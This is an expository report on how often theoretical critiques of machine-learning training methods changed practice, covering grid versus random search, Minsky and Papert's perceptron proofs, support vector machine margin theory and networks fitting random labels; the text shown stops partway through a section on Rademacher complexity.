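# How often theoretical critiques of machine-learning training methods changed practice

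## What a theoretical critique is, and what counts as a change in practice

In machine learning, a program gets its behavior from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes out. Most popular methods began as something that worked on a test problem, and proofs came later or not at all. Some of these proofs showed that a popular method could fail, or that it worked for a different reason than its inventors had given. Adam, a rule for adjusting neural networks during training, drew a critique of this kind, and so did batch normalization, a component of many image classifiers.

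The historical record can partly settle whether theoretical critiques of training methods steer the field or go unread outside the theory community. We first need to define what a critique claims and what would count as a response to it.

### Training in brief

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. It takes an input, say a photograph, and returns an output, say a label. A loss function turns the mismatch between that output and the right answer into a single number. Researchers in pattern recognition borrowed the idea from statistical decision theory in the late 1950s, as Mendon-Plasek (2020) recounts in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*. Training means changing the parameters so that the average loss over a collection of examples, the training set, goes down. For neural networks people nearly always do this by gradient steps:

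$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the parameters after $t$ steps, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each step moves in the opposite direction. Computing the gradient over the whole training set takes a lot of computation, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch of examples. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and the equation above is the simplest one. Adam and similar optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients and use them to rescale each parameter's step.

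Somebody has to choose $\eta$, the number of layers, the batch size and many other settings, because gradient steps do not set them. These settings are called hyperparameters. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) defines them as configuration variables that control how an algorithm behaves. Software libraries supply a default value for many of them, which applies unless the user changes it.

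Bergstra and Bengio (2012) write in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that the aim of training is a low expected loss over the whole distribution that the examples come from. A low training loss is only a means to this, because a model that has memorized its training set can have no training error and still be useless on new examples. Practitioners can't compute the expected loss without the whole distribution, so they hold back a validation set for comparing settings and a test set for the final score. Mendon-Plasek describes the same aim in 1955, when Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen wanted a machine to tell a printed A from a printed O on letters it had never encountered.

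A training method can work well without a proof that it will. Theorems about gradient steps usually come with conditions, and a common one is that the loss surface is shaped like a single bowl, so that every downhill path ends at the same bottom. Neural networks break that condition, so the theorem no longer applies, but the method may still work. Theorems about error on new data often have to hold for every conceivable source of data, including absurd ones, so the upper limits they set on error for photographs or English sentences can be far higher than the errors people observe.

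Practitioners can easily test their networks instead of proving results about them. Bergstra and Bengio, for instance, scored their networks on 50,000 images not used in training. Such a score establishes how well one network does on one kind of image, but it gives no assurance about the next problem, as a theorem would.

### Five kinds of critique

A theoretical critique is an argument, based on proof or analysis, that a training method can fail, lacks a guarantee, or does not work for the stated reason. These claims vary greatly in strength.

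The weakest kind of critique is that a method lacks a theoretical guarantee, either because no proof exists or because the published proof has a gap or needs an assumption that real problems violate. The method might still work every time. Users lose little by ignoring the objection if they can test the trained model, but they have more reason to care if they cannot test it under the conditions that matter.

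A proof of non-convergence is stronger because it comes with a counterexample, a constructed problem on which the method provably fails to approach the solution however many steps it takes. Counterexamples can be tiny. Take the loss $x^2$, which has its minimum at zero and the gradient $2x$. A gradient step gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \cdot 2x_t = (1-2\eta)\,x_t .$$

With $\eta = 1$ the factor is $-1$, and $x$ alternates forever between its starting value and the negative of that value. With any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, $x$ shrinks to zero. So gradient descent can fail to converge even on one of the easiest problems, but nobody stopped using it for that reason, because a smaller learning rate fixes the failure. For any counterexample, the useful questions are whether the failure occurs at the settings people use and whether their problems resemble the constructed one, and a correct proof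 may answer neither. Practitioners also stop after a finite number of steps, so a failure that appears only in the limit may never affect them.

Unlike convergence, which concerns the number of steps, consistency concerns the amount of data. A classifier is consistent if its error approaches the lowest possible error as data grow without limit. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is a circle and the method can draw only straight lines. More data will produce a better straight line, but the method can never draw the circle. Neither longer training nor more data can fix this, which is why a proof of inconsistency sounds damning. But people train on finite data, and with two hundred examples the straight line may well be more accurate than a flexible method that would win with two million.

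Some critiques dispute only the usual explanation of why a method works. Refuting that explanation doesn't change how well models already trained with the method perform. It affects people who relied on the explanation to design a successor or to predict where the method would fail.

Finally, an algorithm's updates may not follow the gradient of its stated objective, the quantity that training is supposed to raise or lower. The updates may be a biased estimator of that gradient, meaning that their average over many samples differs from it, or they may not be the gradient of any function. Theorems about the stated objective then do not carry over to the algorithm people run. It may still be better to leave the updates uncorrected, because the mismatch may be what produced the good results.

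Theoretical critiques are distinct from purely empirical ones, such as a second team's failure to reproduce a published score. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren, 2020) is also purely empirical. It found, in a benchmark over 59 data sets, that leaving particular hyperparameters at their defaults was no worse than tuning them. This criticizes a common habit, but only on the basis of measurement. Complaints about standards of scholarship are another separate category. They include *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) and date back at least to Drew McDermott's criticism of the AI community in 1976.

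Theoretical critiques should be separated from empirical ones because an empirical critique comes as a benchmark score, which practitioners already rely on. Counting empirical critiques would make theory look more influential than it is. Many papers mix the two, and a reasonable test of whether a critique is theoretical is whether its argument would still follow from its premises without the experiments.

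### Grading the response

In this report, a practitioner is anyone who trains models to be used or benchmarked, including researchers at AI laboratories. A five-level uptake scale covers their responses to a critique, from doing nothing to giving up the method. The examples below use grid search, which tries every combination from a short list of values for each hyperparameter. Its critics propose drawing the combinations at random.

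| Level | Response | What it would look like for grid search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No visible effect | Authors go on building grids and no textbook mentions the objection |
| 1 | Only explanations or citations changed | Textbooks explain why grids waste trials; authors cite the passage and run a grid |
| 2 | Developers added an optional setting | A tuning library offers random draws next to grids |
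| 3 | The default changed | The library draws at random unless the user asks for a grid |
| 4 | Practitioners abandoned the method | Grids vanish from new papers and code |

The scale measures how much practice changed, not whether it should have. Practitioners are right to ignore a weak critique.

Library defaults are good evidence of practice because many people never change them. *Learning Multiple Defaults for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) observes that users often neglect tuning and keep the values the software's developers chose. A new default can therefore change what people do even if they have never heard of the argument behind it. But the evidence is imperfect, because maintainers may keep an old default for other reasons, such as letting old code reproduce its old results, and experienced teams override defaults anyway.

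Published training recipes, the lists of settings that accompany a released model, better reflect what serious users did, but they tend to give the final values without explaining how they were chosen. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) complain that most papers on reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, report only the final settings or a grid sweep. Companies also choose which recipes to publish.

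Usage counts measure practice without relying on examples that someone chose to showcase. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) reviewed 99 papers in one area of software engineering and found that 63 tuned by hand and only one used random search. It counts grid search in 25 papers in one tally and 27 in another, so its figures are approximate. A count like this also covers only one subfield and gives a student project the same weight as a system with a million users.

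The remaining option is to ask people. Surveys can reveal reasons that code doesn't show, but they only cover people who choose to reply, and busy people drop out. *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues, 2022) used a questionnaire that was open for seven months. Seventy-one people completed the section on methods and goals, and 31 reached the end.

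### A measured case: random search against grid search

Bergstra and Bengio's critique of grid search is one of the few that have a survey to go with them, and its mathematics is short.

Write $\lambda$ for a choice of $K$ hyperparameters and $\Psi(\lambda)$ for the validation loss of the model that results. Tuning means trying some number $S$ of settings and keeping the best. In a grid search the user picks a set of values $L^{(k)}$ for each hyperparameter and tries all combinations, so

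$$S = \prod_{k=1}^{K} |L^{(k)}| .$$

Trying every combination of four values for each of seven hyperparameters takes $4^7 = 16{,}384$ training runs. Random search draws each setting independently from the same ranges and stops when the budget runs out.

The argument depends on $\Psi$ having low effective dimension, meaning that only a few of the hyperparameters make much difference. In the simplest case there are two hyperparameters and only the first matters much, so $\Psi(\lambda_1,\lambda_2) \approx g(\lambda_1)$. A grid of nine trials then tests three values of $\lambda_1$, three times each, while nine random trials test nine values. In general, with $n$ trials in $d$ dimensions, a grid tests $n^{1/d}$ distinct values of each hyperparameter and random search tests $n$. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 trials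 in six dimensions, where a grid tests about two values of each hyperparameter and random search tests 60.

To build a fine grid over only the hyperparameters that matter and fix the rest, a user would have to know which ones matter, and this varies between data sets. Bergstra and Bengio fitted a statistical model of $\Psi$ for a neural network with seven hyperparameters on eight image data sets, and found that between one and four of the seven mattered, depending on the data set. The learning rate always mattered, but the others varied. For example, the number of hidden units mattered on one data set and the penalty on large weights on another. Even a grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters requires 256 runs, and the user would still have to guess which hyperparameters to include.

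Random searches of eight trials matched or beat the grid searches in an earlier study by Larochelle and colleagues, which had tuned the same kind of network on the same data with 100 trials on average. When the search space grew to include ways of preprocessing the images, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grid searches consistently, and with 64 or more it found better models than the smaller space had yielded.

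If the good settings fill 1% of the search space, the chance that $T$ random trials hit them at least once is $1 - 0.99^T$, or about 63% for 100 trials and 95% for 300. This chance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or the shape of the target region. For grids, the shape matters a great deal. In a simulation that isolated the effect of geometry, some grids did best when the target was a cube, but none was competitive when it was long and thin, which is the shape that low effective dimension produces. This is because a thin target parallel to the grid's axes tends to contain several grid points or none. If the target is tilted, the grid can come close to random search again, depending on the angle.

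Bergstra and Bengio acknowledged that their conclusion has conditions. They granted that grids are reliable with one or two hyperparameters. They also compared random search with an expert who had combined hand-tuning with grids, using deep belief networks, an older kind of layered model with up to 32 hyperparameters. Random search used 128 trials, while the expert had averaged 41. Random search did better on one data set, equally well on four and worse on three.

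This critique doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds. A grid refined indefinitely will get arbitrarily close to the best setting of any smooth $\Psi$, so the objection is that grids are wasteful, not that they fail to converge. The critique most resembles a counterexample, a class of functions on which grids do badly, but it came with evidence that real tuning problems belong to that class. Eimer and colleagues found further support in reinforcement learning a decade later, where one or two hyperparameters dominated in each environment, though usually not the same ones.

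The remedy was also easy to adopt. Random search runs on the same tools as grid search and takes no more code. Users can stop it at any point, and a crashed run doesn't invalidate the others. We would therefore expect practitioners to act on this critique if they act on any.

### What conference authors did

Eight years later, *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020) reported how researchers with papers at these two leading conferences ran their experiments. The response rates were 35.6% and 48.6%, according to Varoquaux's summary. The vast majority of respondents with empirical papers tuned their hyperparameters. Almost half of these did it by hand, and most of the rest used grid search. They typically tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 training runs. The projection argument is especially strong with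 five hyperparameters, because a full grid takes 32 runs with two values each and 243 with three, so a grid of fewer than 50 runs cannot try three values of every hyperparameter.

Manual search and grid search, which Bergstra and Bengio named in 2012 as the most widely used strategies, were still the top two. *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022) also calls grid search the most common tuning method in its field. Among the four main methods in the survey by Hasebrook and colleagues, random search came last, behind manual tuning, Bayesian optimization and grid search.

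Textbooks and tutorials still repeat the critique, often with the original nine-trial picture, and tuning libraries offer random search as an option. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), a tutorial, shows readers how to switch an R package from grid to random search, but cautions that random search is less systematic, harder to interpret and harder to reproduce. (Bergstra and Bengio had claimed the opposite about reproducibility, and anyone who records the random seed can repeat the search.) This is level 2 on the scale because explanations changed and an option exists, but the usual default stayed the same.

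A lower rating would leave out the option, and a higher one would need evidence that grid search was displaced. Whether it was displaced may matter less than it seems, because keeping a familiar method is reasonable where any sensible search works well enough. *Contrasting the Hyperparameter Tuning Impact Across Software Defect Prediction Scenarios* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of grid search, random search and two more sophisticated methods, which found no significant difference in accuracy at predicting which parts of a program contain bugs.

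### Why attribution is harder

Attribution means judging whether the critique caused the change. Occasionally an author settles this by explaining the choice. *Multi-Task Learning for Argumentation Mining* (2019) lists the advantages of random search that Bergstra and Bengio identified and gives them as the reason for using it. Most authors don't explain their choice, and a citation alone may be a justification added afterward.

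The survey cannot fill the gap because it covers one point in time and has no counterpart from before 2012. The share of grid search might have fallen from overwhelming to merely large without anyone recording it. People who stopped using grid search may also have moved past random search to other methods. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) gave the result of a 2020 contest in their title, *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*. Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose the next trial. Someone who adopted it because grids waste trials accepted the critique without following the recommendation to use random search, so a count of random searches misses that person. Bergstra and Bengio themselves thought adaptive methods of this sort were the most promising direction, and offered random search as the baseline to beat.

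Random search is also part of other methods. Successive halving, which *PriorBand* (Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues, 2023) builds on, draws many settings at random, trains each briefly, keeps the best fraction and trains those for longer. It is unclear whether this counts as uptake of the 2012 argument.

Cost is the main rival explanation, both for the use of simple methods and for any move away from grids. Varoquaux thinks the simple methods and small budgets in the survey most likely reflect the cost of training modern models. Mallik and colleagues say much the same of deep learning generally, and cite an estimate that one training run of the language model GPT-3 would occupy a thousand graphics processors for months. Nobody runs a 60-point search of either kind at that cost. If grids disappear from the largest training projects, it will be mainly because of cost, not effective dimension.

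Habit and audience also affect which search method people choose. Two academics told Hasebrook and colleagues that they used grid search because their research communities knew it and they would have had to explain a less familiar method in the paper. Another interviewee avoided random search because it felt uncontrolled. Neither reason has to do with the projection argument, so refining that argument would not have persuaded them.

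Participants' accounts of why practice changed can be unreliable. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, who reviewed more than 40 works on the field's past in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, warn that popular histories by practitioners rely on personal anecdote, give too much room to events close to the author, and can spread false claims. Better evidence combines a reason written down when the change happened, in a code commit or a training recipe, with a change that matches the specific repair the critique proposed. Timing helps only if no alternative that needed less compute or performed better arrived in the same years.

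## Limits and missing guarantees: perceptrons, support vector machines and neural networks

Researchers have largely abandoned neural networks twice, and people usually attribute both declines to theory. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that the simplest networks cannot compute certain functions, and for more than a decade few people in artificial intelligence worked on networks of any kind. In the 1990s many researchers left neural networks for support vector machines, which had a theory of error on new data. If theory caused either decline, it changed practice far more than Bergstra and Bengio's case against grid search did.

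### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a late-1950s machine that learned to recognize patterns, is the ancestor of today's neural networks. Given two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, its simplest version outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$ and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold $\theta$.

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute it, a perceptron would have to satisfy four conditions, one for each of the inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1):

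$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta .$$

Adding the second and third inequalities gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta \ge \theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which contradicts the fourth. No weights satisfy all the inequalities, so more training or more data cannot help.

A network with a second layer can compute XOR. One unit computes "at least one input is 1", another computes "both inputs are 1", and a third switches on when the first is on and the second is off.

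In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied a more general machine than the one above. It has a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the pixels in an image, and training adjusts only the weights that combine their outputs. XOR is easy with a detector connected to both inputs, so the interesting question is how many pixels a single detector needs. To compute parity, which is whether the number of black pixels is odd, at least one detector must be connected to every pixel.

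To prove this, suppose no detector depends on more than $m$ of the $n$ pixels. Any function of $m$ pixels that are each 0 or 1 is a polynomial of degree at most $m$, so the weighted sum of the detectors is also a polynomial of degree at most $m$. Average that sum over every reordering of the pixels. Reordering doesn't change parity, so the average still lies above the threshold for odd counts and below it for even ones (after a small shift of the threshold, if some image's sum equals it exactly). The average depends only on the number of black pixels $k$, and it is a polynomial in $k$ of degree at most $m$. As $k$ goes from 0 to $n$, this polynomial crosses the threshold $n$ times, so its degree is at least $n$, and therefore $m = n$.

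Determining whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, is also hard for perceptrons. According to Papert's *One AI or Many?* (1988), a small single-layer perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, but it takes a very large network to tell one connected object from several parts.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several trained layers. They offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement. They had reason for pessimism, because although people in the 1960s knew that multilayer networks could represent more functions, nobody had a good way to train all the layers.

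### Whether the book caused the decline

Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that his book *Perceptrons* "put a stop to those". Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes this remark, but the interviews and documents he collected suggest that perceptron research began to decline before the book appeared.

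Two of the three main American groups had left the field before the book appeared. Researchers at SRI, a research institute in California, moved to robotics when the money for their Minos machine ran out in 1966. Bernard Widrow, who had also had trouble with his network machines in the mid-1960s, had turned to antennas and telephone systems. Only Rosenblatt carried on, and until his death in a boating accident in 1971 he was working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak.

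Rosenblatt's money problems also began before 1969. The Office of Naval Research, probably his only backer, made grants of around $40,000 or $50,000. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could spend millions but preferred symbolic AI, which builds programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Marvin Denicoff, who had managed research grants at the naval office, told Olazaran that well before the book came out, Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums because he wasn't promising practical results. Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget restricted the Pentagon to funding research with direct military relevance. A Cornell colleague blamed the amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's grants.

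The researchers concerned already knew about the limitation. Rosenblatt had repeatedly pointed out the connectedness problem himself. His colleague David Block replied to *Perceptrons* in 1970 that people can't tell whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, and that perceptron researchers had regarded the single-layer machine as a "temporary handhold". Widrow similarly said in his interview that the proofs were good mathematics about machines simpler than the ones he was building.

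The dates don't rule out the critique's influence, though, because many of the book's arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s. Olazaran thinks they contributed to the crisis before they were in print. Minsky and Papert also wanted this result, at least in part. Papert admits that "some hostility" lay behind the research, along with a feeling that network research was wasting funds and effort. Still, the evidence doesn't support the simple story that the publication of a theorem closed the field.

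*A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that people came to read the proofs as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI was establishing itself and needed to justify its position. Olazaran is a sociologist who holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, so he was likely to find this kind of explanation. But people did read more into the proofs than they showed, and Papert, who was on the other side of the controversy, describes this too. He says that AI researchers wanted universal mechanisms and so took *Perceptrons* as proof that networks were universally bad, although more than half of the book was about what perceptrons can do. Minsky and Papert both had reasons to slant their accounts. Minsky took credit for the decline while networks were still out of favor, and Papert played it down after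 they had come back.

In *Foreword*, written for a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) says that whether the book killed neural network research is the wrong question. He would rather ask what Minsky and Papert understood that network researchers had missed. That may be the better question for someone who builds networks, but it doesn't help measure the book's influence.

This is level 4 on the uptake scale, abandonment, with weak attribution. The abandonment also matches the theorems poorly. Widrow's work on antennas and telephones successfully used the Adaline, a single trainable unit with the same basic limits as a one-layer perceptron. So practitioners kept using the kind of device the proofs covered, where it suited the problem, and dropped multilayer networks, about which Minsky and Papert had only a hunch.

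That hunch was wrong. In 1986 backpropagation, a way to compute the gradient for every layer at once, became widely known and revived interest in neural networks. One demonstration network learned XOR after 2,232 repetitions of the training cycle, a result Papert thought could be read as either a triumph or an embarrassment.

### Margins and support vector machines

The revived networks had a different weakness, the lack of a theoretical guarantee. They often had more weights than training examples, and the standard theory gave no reason to expect such a model to do well on new data.

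Vladimir Vapnik had been developing that theory since the 1960s. Its central quantity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight-line classifiers in the plane can do this for three points but not four, as XOR shows. With $N$ inputs, the VC dimension of linear classifiers is $N+1$. With high probability, the error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the VC dimension and shrinks with the number of examples, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a class that can fit anything.

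Vapnik's way around this was to use the margin. Let each example have inputs $x_i$ and a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier output the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. The margin of an example is its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if it is on the wrong side:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b)}{\|w\|} .$$

The margin $\gamma$ of the classifier is the distance from its boundary to the closest training example. If we scale $w$ so that the closest examples satisfy $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) = 1$, the margin equals $1/\|w\|$, so the widest margin comes from the smallest $w$ that still separates the classes. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) gives a theorem that justifies seeking a wide margin. If all inputs lie within a sphere of radius $R$, separators with margin $\gamma$ have a VC dimension of at most $\min(R^2/\gamma^2, N) + 1$, where $N$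 is the number of input dimensions. When the margin is wide enough that $R^2/\gamma^2$ is less than $N$, the bound no longer depends on $N$.

A single mislabeled example can make perfect separation impossible. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, therefore let examples violate the margin at a price. In the form most people use now, training solves

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0 .$$

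Here $\xi_i$ measures how badly example $i$ violates the margin, and the user chooses $C$, the weight given to violations. Using the sum of violations makes the problem convex, the single bowl described in the previous section, so every run ends at the same classifier. Minimizing the number of errors would be more natural, but it is computationally intractable in general.

So far the boundary is a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. To draw a curve, one can add products of inputs as new features. XOR becomes linearly separable with $x_1x_2$ as a feature, and a circle becomes a straight line in terms of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. But the number of products grows very quickly. Cortes and Vapnik mention that polynomials of degree 4 or 5 in 200 inputs may need a billion features.

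The kernel trick avoids computing them. The best $w$ is always a weighted sum of training examples, so the classifier needs only dot products between examples, and a simple function can often supply these directly. With two inputs, for instance,

$$(u \cdot v)^2 = u_1^2v_1^2 + 2u_1u_2v_1v_2 + u_2^2v_2^2 = \phi(u)\cdot\phi(v), \qquad \phi(u) = (u_1^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,u_1u_2,\ u_2^2).$$

Squaring one number gives the same answer as building both feature vectors and multiplying them. For a kernel $K(u,v) = \phi(u)\cdot\phi(v)$, the classifier is

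$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b\Big),$$

where most of the $\alpha_i$ are zero. The examples with nonzero $\alpha_i$ are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary.

### When the guarantee is useful

The simplest bound with a margin in it comes from Rosenblatt's own machine. Suppose that every example satisfies $\|x\| \le R$ and that some unit vector $u$ separates them with margin $\gamma$, so that $y\,(u \cdot x) \ge \gamma$. The perceptron starts at $w = 0$ and adds $yx$ to $w$ whenever it makes a mistake. Each mistake raises $u \cdot w$ by at least $\gamma$. It also raises $\|w\|^2$ by at most $R^2$, because $y\,(w \cdot x) \le 0$ on a mistake. After $M$ mistakes,

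$$M\gamma \le u \cdot w \le \|w\| \le \sqrt{M}\,R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \frac{R^2}{\gamma^2} .$$

In a single pass through $n$ random examples, each example is new to the perceptron when it arrives. If we stop the pass at a random point, the expected error on the next example is therefore at most

$$\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2 n} .$$

Vapnik's theory gives the same bounds for the widest-margin separator, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The table shows the value of this expression for two training set sizes.

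| Margin as a fraction of $R$ | 1,000 examples | 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.17% |
| 0.03 | 111% | 1.9% |
| 0.01 | 1,000% | 17% |
| 0.003 | 11,111% | 185% |

An upper limit on error above 50% guarantees nothing better than guessing between two classes, and a limit above 100% is true of every classifier. At a margin of 0.01, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% takes a million examples. The guarantee is informative for data with a wide gap between the classes, where a practitioner would expect little trouble anyway.

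Cortes and Vapnik relied more on a different limit. If we remove an example that is not a support vector and train again, the boundary stays where it was, so the classifier still gets that example right. Only support vectors can be misclassified when left out, so for separable data the expected error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. They report that this ratio can be as low as 0.03 on a real problem with a billion-dimensional feature space. An upper limit of 3% is useful, but users learn it only after training, when they could instead measure the error on a test set.

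### From theory to adoption

Vapnik describes support vector machines as algorithms built on his theory, which had been purely theoretical until the 1990s. Guyon, in *Data Mining History*, recalls a less orderly process. She had compared neural networks with kernel methods in Paris in 1989 and noticed an optimal-margin algorithm by two physicists working nearby. She then shared an office at Bell Labs with Vapnik, who was promoting his own optimal-margin algorithm from the 1960s while everybody else worked on multilayer networks. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, decided to program Vapnik's algorithm in the three months before they moved to Berkeley.

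The linear version worked, and Vapnik suggested adding products of features. Guyon instead proposed the kernel trick, which she knew from a 1960s method called potential functions. Vapnik resisted at first because the inventors of potential functions had belonged to a rival team at his institute in Russia, but Boser tried it anyway. This account is Guyon's own recollection, written decades later, and it shows her in a favorable light. Still, the bounds seem unlikely to have been the trigger, because the algorithm had already existed for some 25 years. The theory supplied the idea of a wide margin, but people wanted the method only after Boser implemented it with the kernel trick.

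The first paper on support vector machines, *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992), already reported good results on character recognition compared with other learning algorithms. In 1995, *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues including Guyon, Cortes and Vapnik, compared many methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

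| Method | Adjustable parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 4,010 | 8.4% |
| Three nearest neighbors | none | 2.4% |
| LeNet 1 (convolutional network) | about 3,000 | 1.7% |
| Fully connected network | about 123,300 | 1.6% |
| LeNet 4 | about 17,000 | 1.1% |
| LeNet 5, with extra distorted images | 60,000 | 0.9% |
| Three LeNet 4s combined by boosting, with extra distorted images | not given | 0.7% |

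The comparison also included an optimal-margin classifier, but the boosted networks had the lowest error rate, at 0.7%. The results on these digits therefore gave nobody a reason to abandon neural networks. However, the boosted networks were convolutional, so their designers had built in knowledge about images, such as that a feature can appear anywhere in the picture. A support vector machine did not need this design work.

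The fully connected network in the table had about twice as many weights as training images but still made few errors, which is hard to explain with capacity theory. LeCun and colleagues called this "somewhat of a mystery". They guessed that training starts with small weights, which make the network behave like a simple linear model, and that its capacity grows only as the weights grow.

Support vector machines spread quickly to other problems. A tutorial by Burges lists speaker identification, face detection, charmed quark detection and Thorsten Joachims's work on sorting texts by topic. Text suits the method well, and it is the application where the theory most closely matched the practitioner's problem. If every word in the vocabulary is an input, there are easily more inputs than training documents, which raises a worry about overfitting. A bound that depends on the margin instead of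 the number of inputs addresses that worry.

But the bounds were only one of many possible reasons to switch to support vector machines. Because the training problem was convex, two people with the same data and settings got the same classifier, whereas a neural network could give a different result on each run. Users typically had to choose only $C$ and one kernel parameter, and even Bergstra and Bengio conceded that grid search is reliable for two settings. Free packages such as Joachims's SVMlight, and later LIBSVM, let people use the method without understanding the derivation. Cristianini and Schölkopf (2002) also stress convenience in *Support Vector Machines and Kernel Methods*, writing that researchers could now learn nonlinear functions with the conceptual and computational ease of linear methods.

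These causes are difficult to separate because they arrived together and the theory was partly responsible for some of the others. The norm $\|w\|$ appears both in the bound and in one of the two terms of the convex objective. Still, counting every user of the software as someone the bounds had persuaded would give theory too much credit. A user who picks $C$ on a validation set is relying on measurement, and would have done the same if nobody had proved anything about margins.

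This episode rates level 3, a changed default, with partial attribution. By the late 1990s, many machine-learning researchers tried a support vector machine first, though banks still used neural networks to detect card fraud and psychologists still used them to model the mind. The theory deserves more credit here than in 1969 because it came with a replacement that people could run.

### Two bets and a reversal

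In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed the group at Bell Labs, made two bets with Vapnik. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theoretical understanding, with conditions and bounds, of why big neural networks do well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, but added that he would also win if he worked it out himself. In the second bet, Vapnik wagered that by 2005 nobody would be using big networks trained by backpropagation like those of 1995.

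Each man lost the bet he had proposed. As Vapnik had argued, no theory explained why the networks worked, and that was still true in 2000. He expected practitioners to abandon the networks for that reason, but people were still using them in 2005.

A competition result brought neural networks back to the center of machine learning. ImageNet was an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with well over a million labeled images. The best error rate in its first two years was 25.8%. In 2012 AlexNet, the only deep network entered, had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks.

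Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, ask why this win mattered so much when a Swiss team had already won four computer vision contests with deep networks in the preceding sixteen months. Part of their answer is that ImageNet was much larger than PASCAL VOC, the better-established contest, which had fewer than 20,000 images and 20 categories in 2010. They argue that ImageNet also changed how researchers judged methods. Researchers came to expect progress from more data and computing power, which favors neural networks over methods that do well on small data sets. If so, the choice between the two methods depended on test conditions in both decades. No one had supplied the missing guarantee, but its absence didn't slow the change.

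### Networks that fit random labels

The old theory could still explain the success of these networks if their architecture, or penalties and other constraints in training, kept their effective capacity low however many weights they had. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this by replacing the true labels of the training images with random ones. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a model can lower its training error only by memorizing them.

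"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters fitted all the randomly labeled training images, using the same settings as for true labels and only slightly longer training. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. When trained on true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. Adding a penalty on large weights and extra distorted images raised that to 89.05%. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels. Networks also fitted images of pure noise.

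The damage to capacity arguments is easiest to see with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers can match random labels $\sigma_i = \pm 1$:

$$\text{complexity of } \mathcal{H} \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\big(\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)\big)\Big].$$

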